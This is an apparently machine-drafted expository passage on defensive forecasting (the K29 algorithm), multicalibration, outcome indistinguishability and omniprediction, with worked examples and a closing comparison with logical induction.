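But the resulting forecasts are not always sensible. If Sceptic bets only that there will be more 1s than forecast, the forecaster says 1 every time, so there never are. If Sceptic bets on bias in both directions, with very small stakes, the forecaster says 1 when the total of past outcomes is above the total of past forecasts, and 0 when it is below. The total error then never exceeds 1, which is far better than the law of large numbers requires, but no forecast is between 0 and 1. Perdomo and Recht show that this method produces the copying forecaster,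 who repeats the previous outcome.

Sceptic's order in these examples doesn't depend on the forecast, so there is usually no price at which Sceptic would stop buying or selling. The probabilities are useful only if at least some of the tests depend on the forecast, as calibration tests do. Tests are easy to combine because the sum of several continuous betting strategies is also a continuous strategy.

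### K29

K29 is the best-known algorithm of this kind. It uses a list of features, Φ(x, p), which are numbers calculated from the context x and the forecast p. Each feature is a test of the forecasts. One that always equals 1 tests for overall bias, one that equals 1 on even days and 0 on odd days tests for bias on even days, and one that peaks at p = 0.7 and falls gradually toward 0 on either side tests calibration near 0.7. The features may depend on the context in any way but must be continuous in p.

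For each feature, the forecaster keeps a running total of the error y − p multiplied by the feature. Together these totals form a vector

R_T = Σ (y_t − p_t) Φ(x_t, p_t), summed over the first T rounds.

The aim is to keep this vector short. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the inner product of two lists, which is what you get by multiplying matching entries and adding up, and ‖a‖² for ⟨a, a⟩, the squared length. Expanding the square shows how the length changes in round t:

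‖R_t‖² = ‖R_{t−1}‖² + 2(y_t − p_t) S_t(p_t) + (y_t − p_t)² ‖Φ(x_t, p_t)‖²,

where

S_t(p) = Σ ⟨Φ(x_t, p), Φ(x_s, p_s)⟩ (y_s − p_s), summed over the earlier rounds s.

The middle term is twice what Sceptic would gain by buying S_t(p) tickets at price p. Because S_t is continuous, the forecaster can choose p so that this term is not positive. The forecaster predicts 1 if S_t(1) ≥ 0. Otherwise, it predicts 0 if S_t(0) ≤ 0. If neither condition holds, it predicts a value of p at which S_t(p) = 0. In this last case S_t is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so the forecaster can find such a p by repeatedly halving the interval. Ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth.

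Without the middle term, ‖R_t‖² rises by at most (y_t − p_t)² ‖Φ(x_t, p_t)‖² per round. The error is at most 1, so if no feature list is longer than M, each rise is at most M². After T rounds ‖R_T‖² ≤ M²T, and taking the square root and dividing by T gives

‖R_T / T‖ ≤ M/√T.

Every feature's average error therefore tends to 0 on any sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

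The name K29 comes from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers. Kolmogorov expanded the same kind of square, and the middle terms averaged out to 0 because he assumed that the outcomes were random. K29 makes no assumption about the outcomes and gets rid of the middle terms by its choice of forecasts. The original 2005 paper derived the algorithm less directly, from the strong law with stakes shrinking towards 0, and that derivation gave no formal guarantee. The derivation from Kolmogorov's proof came later the same year.

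### K29 on the alternating sequence

Suppose the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and K29 uses two features, the constant 1 and an indicator that equals 1 on even days and 0 on odd days. The inner product of two days' features is 2 if both days are even and 1 otherwise. Neither feature depends on p, so S_t is a single number each day, and K29 forecasts 1 if S_t is at least 0 and 0 if it is negative.

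| Day | S_t | Forecast | Outcome | Error (y − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three forecasts are wrong and all the later ones are right. Because there are no new errors after day 3, S_t stays at −1 on odd days and 0 on even days for as long as the pattern continues. The rule for ties doesn't matter much. If K29 forecast 0 when S_t = 0, it would make two mistakes instead of three. After six days the two average errors are −1/6 and 1/6. They form a vector of length 0.24, which is within the guaranteed bound of √2/√6, or about 0.58.

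Without the even-day feature, K29 would forecast 1, 0, 1, 0 and be wrong every day. Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* calls the missing property resolution. It requires the average error to be close to 0 among rounds with similar contexts, such as the even days.

Forecasts can be calibrated and have good resolution but still be wrong when we group them by forecast and situation together. Suppose that in each of two cities the forecaster says 0.4 half the time and 0.6 half the time. In the first city it rains after 20% of the 0.4s and 80% of the 0.6s. In the second it rains after 60% of the 0.4s and 40% of the 0.6s. Over both cities together, it rains after 40% of the 0.4s and 60% of the 0.6s, so the forecasts are calibrated. Each city's average forecast is also right, because the average is 0.5 and it rains half the time. But within either city every forecast is off by 0.2.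 To detect this, K29 needs features that depend jointly on the city and the forecast.

### A tighter bound, and infinitely many features

Vovk also gives a slightly better version, K29*, which adds ½‖Φ(x_t, p)‖²(1 − 2p) to S_t(p). This pulls the forecasts towards 0.5 and guarantees that

‖R_T‖² ≤ Σ p_t(1 − p_t) ‖Φ(x_t, p_t)‖².

Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the bound on the average error falls from M/√T to M/(2√T). On the alternating sequence, K29*'s forecasts begin 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.625, 0.375, 0.8125, so they approach the pattern gradually.

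Whatever method the forecaster uses, an opponent can force errors at least as large as the K29* bound. If the opponent picked the outcome at random, with probability p_t of a 1, the squared length of R would rise by p_t(1 − p_t)‖Φ(x_t, p_t)‖² on average. So at least one of the two outcomes raises it by at least that much, and the opponent can choose such an outcome in every round.

Both algorithms use the features only through their inner products, so we can replace the inner product with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two rounds are. This allows infinitely many features. The algorithm then looks for a forecast p such that, among earlier rounds with similar contexts and forecasts close to p, the errors roughly cancel.

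For example, Vovk constructs a kernel that covers all sufficiently smooth tests of calibration. One such test gives full weight to forecasts between 0.675 and 0.725, with the weight falling to zero at 0.625 and 0.775. Over a million rounds, Vovk's bound keeps the total weighted error below about 3,700. If the weights add up to 100,000, the weighted frequency of 1s is within 0.04 of the weighted average forecast. The bound is useless if only a few thousand forecasts fall in the range.

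In their original paper, Vovk and colleagues ran K29 without any context on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule, which predicts roughly the fraction of 1s so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, then rose during the ones but stayed near 0.5 for a while. Laplace's rule averages all the bits so far, so its forecasts fell only to about 0.25 and then rose only to 0.5. The experiment shows that K29 can respond to a change, but the data were artificial and there was only one run of each kind.

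### Discontinuous tests

If Sceptic's bet jumps as the forecast changes, for example from buying one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 to selling one otherwise, there may be no forecast that stops Sceptic from winning.

The forecaster can get around this by randomising between two forecasts on either side of the jump. Call them p and q, with S(p) positive and S(q) negative, and choose the probabilities so that Sceptic's average order is 0. If the forecaster says p with probability w, Sceptic's expected gain is

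w S(p)(q − p),

whatever the outcome, provided that nobody chooses the outcome after seeing the draw. By bringing p and q closer together, the forecaster can make this gain as small as they like. In the example, a fair coin toss between 0.499 and 0.501 leaves Sceptic with an expected gain of a tenth of a cent.

Vovk shows that this randomised method is the continuous method applied to a blurred copy of Sceptic's strategy. Between points on a grid of possible forecasts, the blurred strategy's order is a weighted average of Sceptic's orders at nearby grid points. The blurred strategy is continuous, so the forecaster can find a forecast that defeats it. The forecaster then picks one of the nearby grid points at random, using the same weights as probabilities. On a grid spaced at 0.05, for example, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2.

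Vovk and Shafer's theorem about randomised forecasts, which V'yugin restates, lets the forecaster bet too, against the random number generator, and so avoids using expected gains. The forecaster can ensure that either Sceptic's capital stays bounded or the forecaster's own capital grows without limit. In the second case, the generator failed to produce properly random numbers.

### More than two outcomes

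"Defensive Forecasting for Linear Protocols" extends the theorem to forecasts with several parts, such as the probabilities of dry weather, rain and snow. It also covers forecasts of a bounded quantity such as temperature, with or without a second forecast of the squared error. In each case Sceptic's order is a vector s, and the gain is ⟨s, y − f⟩, where y is the outcome and f is the forecast.

The intermediate value theorem no longer applies when a forecast has several parts, because such forecasts don't lie on a line. Vovk and colleagues add Sceptic's order to the forecast and then move to the nearest valid forecast. This adjustment is continuous, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some forecast unchanged. At that forecast, either Sceptic orders nothing or the order points directly out of the valid range, and in both cases no outcome can give Sceptic a profit. For example,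 a Sceptic who always bets on dry weather moves the forecast to 100% dry. Garrabrant and colleagues adjust the prices of logical sentences in the same way.

K29 carries over with a similar bound, but the theorem shows only that the right forecast exists. Halving an interval does not work when the forecast has several parts, and the paper leaves open how to find it efficiently. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends the approach to generating outcomes from richer spaces and turns non-linear tests into linear ones by adding dimensions.

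### Levin's priority

Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the continuous theorem to a footnote in a 1976 paper by Leonid Levin, who belonged to Kolmogorov's school. Levin considered tests of randomness, which assign a score t(ω, P) to an entire sequence of outcomes ω and a probability distribution P. A high score is evidence that ω did not come from P. The average score under P must be at most 1, so if ω did come from P, the score reaches C with probability at most 1/C.

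Levin proved that if such a test satisfies a weak form of continuity in the distribution P, there is a choice of P under which no sequence scores more than 1. This is defensive forecasting in one step, since the forecaster chooses a single distribution in advance for the whole future. The result holds even for a universal test, which is as strong as any computable test up to a constant factor, and every sequence passes as random under the resulting "neutral" distribution.

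But no algorithm can compute such a distribution, and treating everything as one sequence would also require probabilities for the contexts. The betting version avoids both problems by defending against one chosen strategy, one round at a time. According to Vovk, Akimichi Takemura found the betting version in June 2004 after hearing Shafer give a talk at the University of Tokyo. Foster and Vohra's earlier work on randomised calibration was independent of Levin's.

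### Bookkeeping or prediction?

Nobody disputes the theorems, but it is less clear what they imply about the future. Perdomo and Recht argue that defensive forecasting is a form of bookkeeping. The algorithm chooses forecasts that cancel past errors, and its guarantee would hold even if the past were unrelated to the future.

Their most striking example concerns quantiles. Each day, a forecaster must announce a temperature, and the actual temperature should be at or below it on 90% of days. A defensive forecaster announces the highest possible temperature if the success rate so far is 90% or less, and the lowest possible temperature otherwise. The success rate converges to 90% on any sequence of temperatures, even though the forecaster uses no temperature measurements.

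The alternating example supports their view. K29 does well from day 4 because someone supplied the even-day feature and the pattern continued. If the pattern reversed after day 6, the next five forecasts would be wrong and the later ones would be right. An opponent who always chose the opposite of the forecast could make K29 wrong every day, but both average errors would still tend to 0.

Even if the method is bookkeeping, its forecasts can be useful. Perdomo and Recht themselves show that, with suitable features, people can act as if each outcome were a coin toss with the announced probability (a lemma linking K29 to outcome indistinguishability makes this precise). Someone who always takes the action that looks best under the forecasts will do about as well on average as the best fixed action in hindsight. With more features, K29 can also predict about as well as any linear function of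 the context. Whoever chooses the features supplies the knowledge about the world, and the algorithm ensures that the forecasts use it.

Vovk points out that contrived forecasts can have a smaller total error than the true probabilities. If we toss a fair coin 10,000 times and always forecast 0.5, the total error will typically be around 50. With enough tosses, it will at some point exceed any fixed multiple of √T, by the law of the iterated logarithm. But K29* with a single constant feature keeps the total error at exactly 0.5. It forecasts 0.5 for the first toss and then, for each later toss, the outcome of the one before. Vovk has little doubt that true probabilities are more useful, but finds it unclear in what respect they are better.

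At least part of the answer seems to be that defensive forecasts only have to withstand one particular Sceptic, while true probabilities withstand all of them. When the copying forecaster says 0, tickets are free, so a new Sceptic who takes one each time can't lose anything and wins a dollar on about half of those tosses. The original Sceptic never made that bet because it tested only for overall bias.

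## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability: passing every test in a chosen class

Suppose half of the mortgage applicants in a neighbourhood would certainly repay and the other half would certainly default. If a bank gives all of them a score of 0.5, the scores are calibrated for the neighbourhood, but the reliable applicants get the same score as the others. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) treat this as a form of algorithmic discrimination. A lender earns more by modelling its main customers in detail, so it might score everyone in a small, poor community at that community's average repayment rate. Checking calibration separately for the community would not reveal the problem.

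Requiring accurate forecasts for every possible subgroup would be too strict. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find a group that did better than forecast, such as the borrowers who repaid. The auditor can't tell from this whether the lender was careless or the borrowers were lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore fix a collection of groups in advance and require that a computer can determine from a person's file whether they belong to each one. One group might be everyone with a certain combination of four attributes. Groups can overlap, and they don't have to involve race or any other protected attribute.

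Another difference is that the forecasting game is online, meaning that forecasts come one at a time, while this setting is batch. The lender uses a random sample of past customers and their outcomes to learn a predictor, a rule that gives a forecast p(x) for every file x. The lender can revise the whole rule as often as it likes before using it.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let y be a person's outcome, 0 or 1, and let α be a small tolerance. A predictor is multiaccurate if, for every group S in the collection,

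|average of y − p(x) over S| ≤ α.

It is multicalibrated if, for every group S and every forecast v,

|average of y − v over the members of S with p(x) = v| ≤ α.

The members of S with forecast v are a slice of S. Nobody can reliably estimate the average outcome in a slice of only a few people, so the full definition ignores the smallest slices, which together make up at most a fraction α of each group.

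The days in the alternating sequence can be treated as a population, half even and half odd. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated, but if the even days are one of the groups, it isn't multiaccurate, because its average error on them is 0.5.

Multiaccuracy allows other mistakes. If everyone has a 50% chance of repaying, a predictor can give a score of 1 to an arbitrary half and 0 to the rest, and its average will be right. Even calibration and multiaccuracy together, which later papers call calibrated multiaccuracy, do not guarantee multicalibration. In the earlier two-city rain example, the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 met both conditions but were off by 0.2 within each city.

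### Patching

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues learn a multicalibrated predictor by repeated correction. The algorithm starts with a forecast of 0.5 for everyone. It finds a slice whose average error is larger than the tolerance, shifts all forecasts in that slice by the average error, and repeats until no such slice remains.

On the alternating sequence, the average error on even days is +0.5, so the first patch moves those forecasts from 0.5 to 1. The average squared error over all days falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The second patch moves the forecasts for odd days from 0.5 to 0, and the squared error falls to 0.

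With overlapping groups, it is less obvious that the process ever stops. Raising the forecasts for young people also raises them for young renters, which may make the average for renters wrong, and correcting that may upset the average for young people again. The proof that this can't go on forever uses the squared error. If the average error in a slice is Δ, shifting a forecast by Δ lowers that person's squared error by

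(y − p)² − (y − p − Δ)² = 2Δ(y − p) − Δ².

The average of y − p over the slice is Δ, so the average reduction there is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Over the whole population, the squared error falls by Δ² times the slice's share of the population. The error starts at 0.25 and can't go below 0, so the number of patches is limited.

For multiaccuracy, the algorithm patches whole groups. If every group contains at least a tenth of the population and the tolerance is 0.05, each patch lowers the squared error by at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025, so 1,000 patches are enough. Multicalibration can take longer because slices are smaller than groups. If the algorithm sorts forecasts into 20 bins and ignores any slice smaller than 1/400 of its group, the same calculation gives a limit of 400,000 patches.

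The finished predictor is a list of instructions of the form "if this person is in group S and the current forecast is v, add Δ". Its size depends on the number of instructions and how hard it is to check membership in each group, not on how complicated the real causes of repayment are.

Patching can start from the forecasts of an accurate model, such as a neural network, instead of from 0.5. It then makes the model multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, which isn't true of every fairness requirement. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts match how often it rained in each. But they break a rule that sunny days must have the same average forecast in both cities, because the forecast chance of rain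 on those days was 80% in the first city and 20% in the second. The forecasts do satisfy multicalibration, though multicalibration can't correct for biased data, or for incomes that are low because of past discrimination. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that other measures may be right in such cases.

The proof assumes that the algorithm knows the average error in each slice. In practice, it has to estimate this from a sample, and the slices depend on earlier patches that it chose using the same sample. After enough patches, it could be fitting chance patterns in the sample. The paper avoids this with methods from differential privacy, which add noise so that no answer depends much on any one person's record. The algorithm submits its current average forecast for a slice and gets a number back only if that average is clearly wrong. The sample then needs to grow only with the logarithm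 of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million roughly doubles it.

### Searching for a violated group

Correcting a slice is easy, but finding one that needs correcting can be very slow. A bank with 100 yes-or-no facts about each customer can define about 63 million groups by specifying the answers to four of them. The basic algorithm may have to check every group before each correction. If the collection contains every group that a small program can recognise, it is too large to search this way.

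A faster search needs a weak agnostic learner, a program that receives examples with labels between −1 and 1. If some group in the collection is noticeably correlated with the labels, the program must return a rule h(x) that is also correlated with them, though perhaps less strongly. The learner is "weak" because a slight correlation is enough, and "agnostic" because no group has to fit the labels well.

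To search among the people with forecast v, the algorithm labels each of them with the error y − v and everyone else with 0. If the forecasts are too low for some group, membership in that group correlates positively with the labels. The learner then returns a rule h, and adding a small multiple of h(x) to the forecasts lowers the squared error. The rule doesn't have to be one of the original groups, because the proof only requires that the error keeps falling.

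Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this search is unavoidable, because any method for multicalibration also gives a weak agnostic learner. Suppose positive and negative labels are about equally common, but membership in some group is correlated with the labels. A predictor that is multicalibrated for the labels can't forecast the overall average for everyone in that group. The rule "1 if the forecast is above average, −1 otherwise" is therefore correlated with the labels. Learning theorists believe that no efficient weak agnostic learner exists for many rich collections of groups.

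### Outcome indistinguishability

A medical board could audit a program that forecasts whether patients will survive five years. The board would receive patients' files, each with an outcome attached. The outcomes would be either what really happened or the results of coin tosses weighted by the program's forecasts. If the board couldn't tell which it had received, its tests would give it no grounds for rejecting the forecasts.

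Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turn this into a definition. A distinguisher A is a program that looks at a file and an outcome and outputs 1 or 0. Let y be the real outcome and let ỹ be a simulated one, which is 1 with probability p(x). The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers if every A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

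The quantity on the left is the distinguisher's advantage. Only the difference matters, and neither output counts as a pass or a fail. Suppose a distinguisher for the alternating sequence outputs 1 exactly when the day is even and the outcome is 1. It outputs 1 on half of the real days. If the predictor always predicts 0.5, the distinguisher outputs 1 on a quarter of the simulated days, so its advantage is 0.25.

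There are four versions of the definition, which differ in how much the distinguisher can find out about the predictor.

| Access | What the distinguisher can use | Relation to multicalibration |
|---|---|---|
| None | The file and the outcome | Equivalent to multiaccuracy |
| Sample | Also the forecast for that person | Equivalent to multicalibration |
| Oracle | Also the forecast for any other file it asks about | Stronger than multicalibration |
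| Code | The program that computes the forecasts | At least as strong as oracle access |

The two equivalences follow from a formula. Before taking the absolute value, the advantage equals

average of (y − p(x)) × [A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)].

The bracket is 1 if the distinguisher accepts the file only with outcome 1, −1 if it accepts the file only with outcome 0, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference. A distinguisher without access to the forecasts can therefore measure only average errors on two groups of people. Conversely, the distinguisher "accept if the person is in S and the outcome is 1" measures the average error on S, multiplied by S's share of the population. Keeping the average error below 0.05 in a group containing a tenth of the population therefore requires an ε of 0.005.

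With sample access, the bracket can also depend on the forecast, so the distinguisher can measure errors on slices, as multicalibration requires. The earlier predictor gives a score of 1 to an arbitrary half of the people and 0 to the rest, when everyone really has a 50% chance. Its simulated outcomes look right on their own, but a distinguisher that also receives the scores will detect that half of the people with a score of 1 have a real outcome of 0, which never happens in the simulation.

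With oracle access, the board could ask what the program would forecast for the same patient at a different age. Dwork and colleagues show that such questions help only if the distinguisher can choose them after seeing the file. If it must ask all its questions beforehand and can keep only a fixed amount of notes, a suitable class of distinguishers with sample access does just as well.

One algorithm works for all four versions. Whenever a distinguisher has an advantage above ε, the algorithm changes the forecasts by half the signed advantage times the bracket. A calculation like the one for patches shows that if the advantage is Δ, the squared error falls by at least Δ² − Δ²/4. When ε is 0.05, the algorithm makes at most 133 updates.

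The number of updates is small even with oracle access, but the predictor can become enormous. If a distinguisher queries the predictor ten times, the updated predictor has to contain ten copies of the previous one to answer the queries. After two updates there may be 100 copies of the original, and after three, 1,000. Dwork and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable under standard assumptions about hard computational problems. They also conclude that if courts use programs to assess risk, auditors should be able to query the programs, because past forecasts alone allow only weaker tests.

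### Forecasts that are wrong but pass

An outcome-indistinguishable predictor can be far from the true probabilities. If nature determines outcomes with something like a secure cryptographic generator, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, but a predictor that assigns everyone 0.5 still passes every efficient distinguisher's test. Dwork and colleagues conclude that an efficient observer can't learn the true laws of nature from data alone.

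Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, treat this freedom as useful when data are scarce. If the class includes all possible distinguishers, the largest distinguishing advantage equals the average distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities, and reducing that distance may take far too much data. A smaller class can be restricted to the errors that matter. For a self-driving car, an overall error rate of 1% could mean that the car occasionally mistakes leaves for an obstacle, or that it regularly misses parked vehicles. A distinguisher restricted to large obstacles would detect the dangerous case.

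The result also depends on what is in the files. A person's genome identifies them almost uniquely but is of little use for predicting whether they will repay a loan. If better information becomes available, the same algorithm can continue from the current predictor with distinguishers that use the new data. Every update still lowers the squared error, so the limit on the total number of updates still applies.

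Forecasting theorists had studied similar requirements. As Dwork and colleagues note, some had asked for calibration on many sets of days at once, such as odd days, even days and prime-numbered days. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved more generally that if the true probabilities are likely to pass a test, whatever those probabilities are, then some forecasting method is also likely to pass it. A distinguisher doesn't have to be this kind of test. It might check whether two groups of patients survive at the same rate, which is true in some possible worlds and false in others. A good predictor then has to reproduce the answer for the actual world.

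### One predictor for many decisions

People who use the same forecasts often have different preferences. One traveller barely minds carrying an umbrella, while another would rather get wet. A loss function gives a number for how bad each combination of action and outcome is. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that serves many loss functions at once. Each user takes the action that looks best under the forecasts, and on average does about as well as they would by following any rule in a chosen class of rules for turning files into actions. Calibration alone guarantees this only for rules based on the forecast, whereas the rules in this class can use everything in the file.

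The original theorem, in *Omnipredictors* (2021), showed that multicalibrated predictors have this property for convex losses that change at a limited rate. Later work found that calibrated multiaccuracy is enough, even for losses that aren't convex. Dwork, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, prove this in three steps, which are easiest to follow if all errors are exactly 0. Let c be any rule in the class, and compare the real world with a simulated one in which the forecasts are the true probabilities:

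1. The average loss from following the forecasts is the same in both worlds, because the forecasts are calibrated.
2. In the simulated world, following the forecasts costs no more than following c, because the forecasts are true there.
3. The average loss from following c is the same in both worlds, because the predictor is multiaccurate.

So following the forecasts also leads to no more loss than following c in the real world. The third step requires multiaccuracy on every set of people for whom c recommends the same action.

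The two cities provide an example. Suppose carrying an umbrella means a loss of 0.5 and getting wet means a loss of 1. It rains half the time in each city, so a traveller who knows only the city loses 0.5 on average with or without an umbrella. A traveller who follows the forecasts carries an umbrella when the forecast is 0.6 but not when it is 0.4, and loses 0.45 on average. The forecasts beat every rule that uses only the city, although they are wrong in both cities. Patching them until they are multicalibrated would lower the loss to 0.40, but omniprediction doesn't require this.

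*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that an omnipredictor's average forecast can be wrong. With only one loss function, for example, a traveller who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 0.5 does as well with a forecast of 0.9 as with the correct 0.6. The paper also studies a stronger condition, which requires the gain from following the forecasts instead of c to be about the same in the real and simulated worlds. This condition is equivalent to calibrated multiaccuracy.

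### The connection to pseudorandomness

The patching method predates multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit the multiaccuracy version to Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, who published it in 2009 in work on pseudorandomness, the study of objects that look random to observers with limited computing power. Their regularity lemma applies to any function with values between 0 and 1, however hard it is to compute, and a class of efficient tests. Combining a small number of the tests gives a simple function that no test in the class can tell apart from the original. If the original function is the true probability of repayment, the simple one is a multiaccurate predictor.

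Dwork, Lee and colleagues point out that multiaccuracy implies Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 hardcore theorem, a well-known result in complexity theory. Suppose there is a yes-or-no function that every small program gets wrong on at least 1% of inputs. Different programs could make their mistakes on different inputs. The theorem shows that there is still a sizeable collection of inputs on which no small program does much better than guessing.

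To derive it, let y be the function's value, 0 or 1, and let p be a multiaccurate predictor of y. Give each input the weight |y − p|, so that inputs count for more where the predictor is further off. Now take a program f that tries to guess y by answering +1 for yes and −1 for no. Its weighted score, counting right answers as positive and wrong ones as negative, is the average of

|y − p| × f × (1 if y = 1, −1 if y = 0) = (y − p) × f.

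By multiaccuracy, this is close to 0, so f does no better than chance on the weighted inputs. The total weight can't be tiny either. The average of |y − p| is the error rate of someone who guesses y by tossing a coin that lands on yes with probability p. The predictor is a fairly small program, so this error rate must be at least 1%.

The same paper finds a parallel in graph theory. Endre Szemerédi's regularity lemma shows that the points of any large, dense network can be divided into a limited number of parts so that the links between most pairs of parts look random. Here each "person" is a pair of points, the outcome is whether a link joins them, and the forecast is the density of links between their parts. Multiaccuracy corresponds to a weaker version of the lemma, due to Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan, and a strict form of multicalibration corresponds to Szemerédi's original. The strict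 form requires most forecasts to be right for all groups at once. Ordinary multicalibration ignores a small part of each group, so in principle every forecast could be wrong for some group.

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, use multicalibration to strengthen the hardcore theorem and related results. Some later proofs need only a weaker condition, calibrated multiaccuracy. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) improves a theorem about telling two distributions apart by replacing multicalibration with this condition, and *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) also relies on calibration and multiaccuracy to prove a hardcore theorem for functions with more than two values. Calibrated multiaccuracy seems to be enough for many purposes, but not for the original fairness problem, because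 people in one of the two cities would still have reason to complain about forecasts that are always off by 0.2.

### Quantiles and variances

Calibration also makes sense for some forecasts that aren't probabilities, such as the 90% quantile of temperature. On about 90% of the days with a forecast of 25 degrees, the temperature should be at most 25.

But calibration doesn't make sense for every quantity. Suppose the task on the alternating sequence is to forecast the variance of each day's outcome. The outcome is certain every day, so the right forecast is always 0. Across the days with that forecast, however, half of the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so their variance is 0.25 and even a perfect forecaster fails the calibration test.

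In *The Scope of Multicalibration*, Noarov and Roth (2023) prove that, under mild conditions, multicalibration is possible for a continuous quantity exactly when the quantity is elicitable, meaning that there is a loss function for which the correct value is always the best forecast. The mean is elicitable because it minimises the average squared error, and the median is elicitable because it minimises the average absolute error, but no such loss function exists for the variance.

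For elicitable quantities, their algorithm replaces y − v with another measure of error that averages 0 when the forecast v is correct. For the 90% quantile, the measure is 0.1 if the outcome is at most v and −0.9 if it is higher. Forecasters can still handle the variance by predicting it together with the mean. In the example, this separates days with a predicted mean of 0 from days with a predicted mean of 1, and the variance within each group is 0.

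### Online versions

A batch algorithm can correct its forecasts for all even days at once, but an online forecaster can't change past forecasts, and an opponent may be choosing the outcomes.

*Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) achieves multicalibration in this setting with randomised forecasts. The forecaster keeps a running total of errors for every combination of a group and a forecast from a fine grid. When a new person arrives, the forecaster uses only the past errors in the groups containing that person to work out, for each possible forecast, whether an outcome of 0 or 1 would be better for the forecaster. It then chooses as in Vovk's method for discontinuous betting strategies, randomising between two neighbouring forecasts if the better outcome is 0 for one and 1 for the other.

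An online algorithm can also solve the batch problem. It goes through a random sample once, as if the people arrived one after another, and the forecasting rules it produces along the way are then used to make predictions. Because it uses each record only once, it can't overfit the sample. But the resulting predictor is random, so two people with identical files may get different scores. Until recently, all methods known to need the smallest possible samples had this drawback. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) give one that produces fixed scores, and extend it to outcome indistinguishability and omniprediction.

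Going through every group in every round is still slow, and impossible if there are infinitely many. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) avoids this by calling a learning algorithm for the whole class of groups, much as batch methods call a weak agnostic learner. It also gives online forecasters a form of omniprediction.

Guarantees against an opponent can be weaker than necessary when the outcomes follow a simple pattern. The algorithm in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) adds finer forecast values only as the data require them, so its errors shrink faster on easier sequences. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) extends this to forecasts with many possible outcomes, such as the next word or part of a word in a text. Multicalibration normally becomes much harder as the number of outcomes grows. This algorithm does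 better if the true probabilities vary in only a few independent ways, without anyone specifying those ways in advance.

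## Whether the theories prove the same thing

Online multicalibration algorithms keep running totals of past errors and choose each forecast to cancel them, as the defensive forecasting algorithm K29 does. Logical induction also sets each day's prices so that a combination of trading strategies gains almost nothing. The three research communities may have found the same result separately.

The main argument that the theories prove the same thing is that every test can be written as a weight w multiplying the error y − p. The weight is a trader's number of shares, Sceptic's number of tickets, 1 for people inside a slice and 0 for people outside it, or A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) for a distinguisher A. The forecaster passes if the sum of the weighted errors is small. Logical induction and defensive forecasting also achieve this in the same way, by combining the tests into one and looking for a forecast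 at which the combined test can't gain. Both need continuous tests because a threshold test may leave no such forecast.

However, similar proofs can solve different problems. Logical induction has to assign probabilities to sentences that may never be proved or disproved, while a lender using multicalibration learns from customers who have already repaid or defaulted. The batch proof for multicalibration uses the fact that each correction lowers the squared error, instead of a fixed point. It also doesn't need continuous tests, because the threshold adversary has to see each forecast before choosing the outcome, and outcomes in a fixed population don't depend on the forecasts.

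The theories seem to prove the same thing when each outcome arrives before the next forecast, and theorems connect them in that setting. In other settings they prove different things, and some of the resemblance is only an analogy.

### One test in every theory

| | Logical induction | Defensive forecasting | Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability (batch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Daily prices for logical sentences | A probability for the next outcome | A rule p(x) learned from a sample |
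| Test | An efficient, continuous trader | Sceptic's continuous strategy, or a list of features | A group, a slice of a group, or a distinguisher |
| Failure | Unlimited possible gains from limited possible losses | Sceptic's capital grows, or a feature's average error stays away from 0 | An average error above α, or an advantage above ε |
| Existence argument | Brouwer's theorem, after merging all traders into one | Intermediate value theorem | Each correction lowers the squared error |
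| Guarantee | No efficient trader exploits the prices | Sceptic's capital never rises; with K29, average errors are at most M/√T | All errors are within the tolerance after a limited number of corrections |

We can compare the columns using the alternating sequence again, with a forecaster who always says 0.5. The test gives a weight of 1 to even days and 0 to odd days. The error y − p is 0.5 on every even day, so the weighted errors add up to n/4 after an even number n of days.

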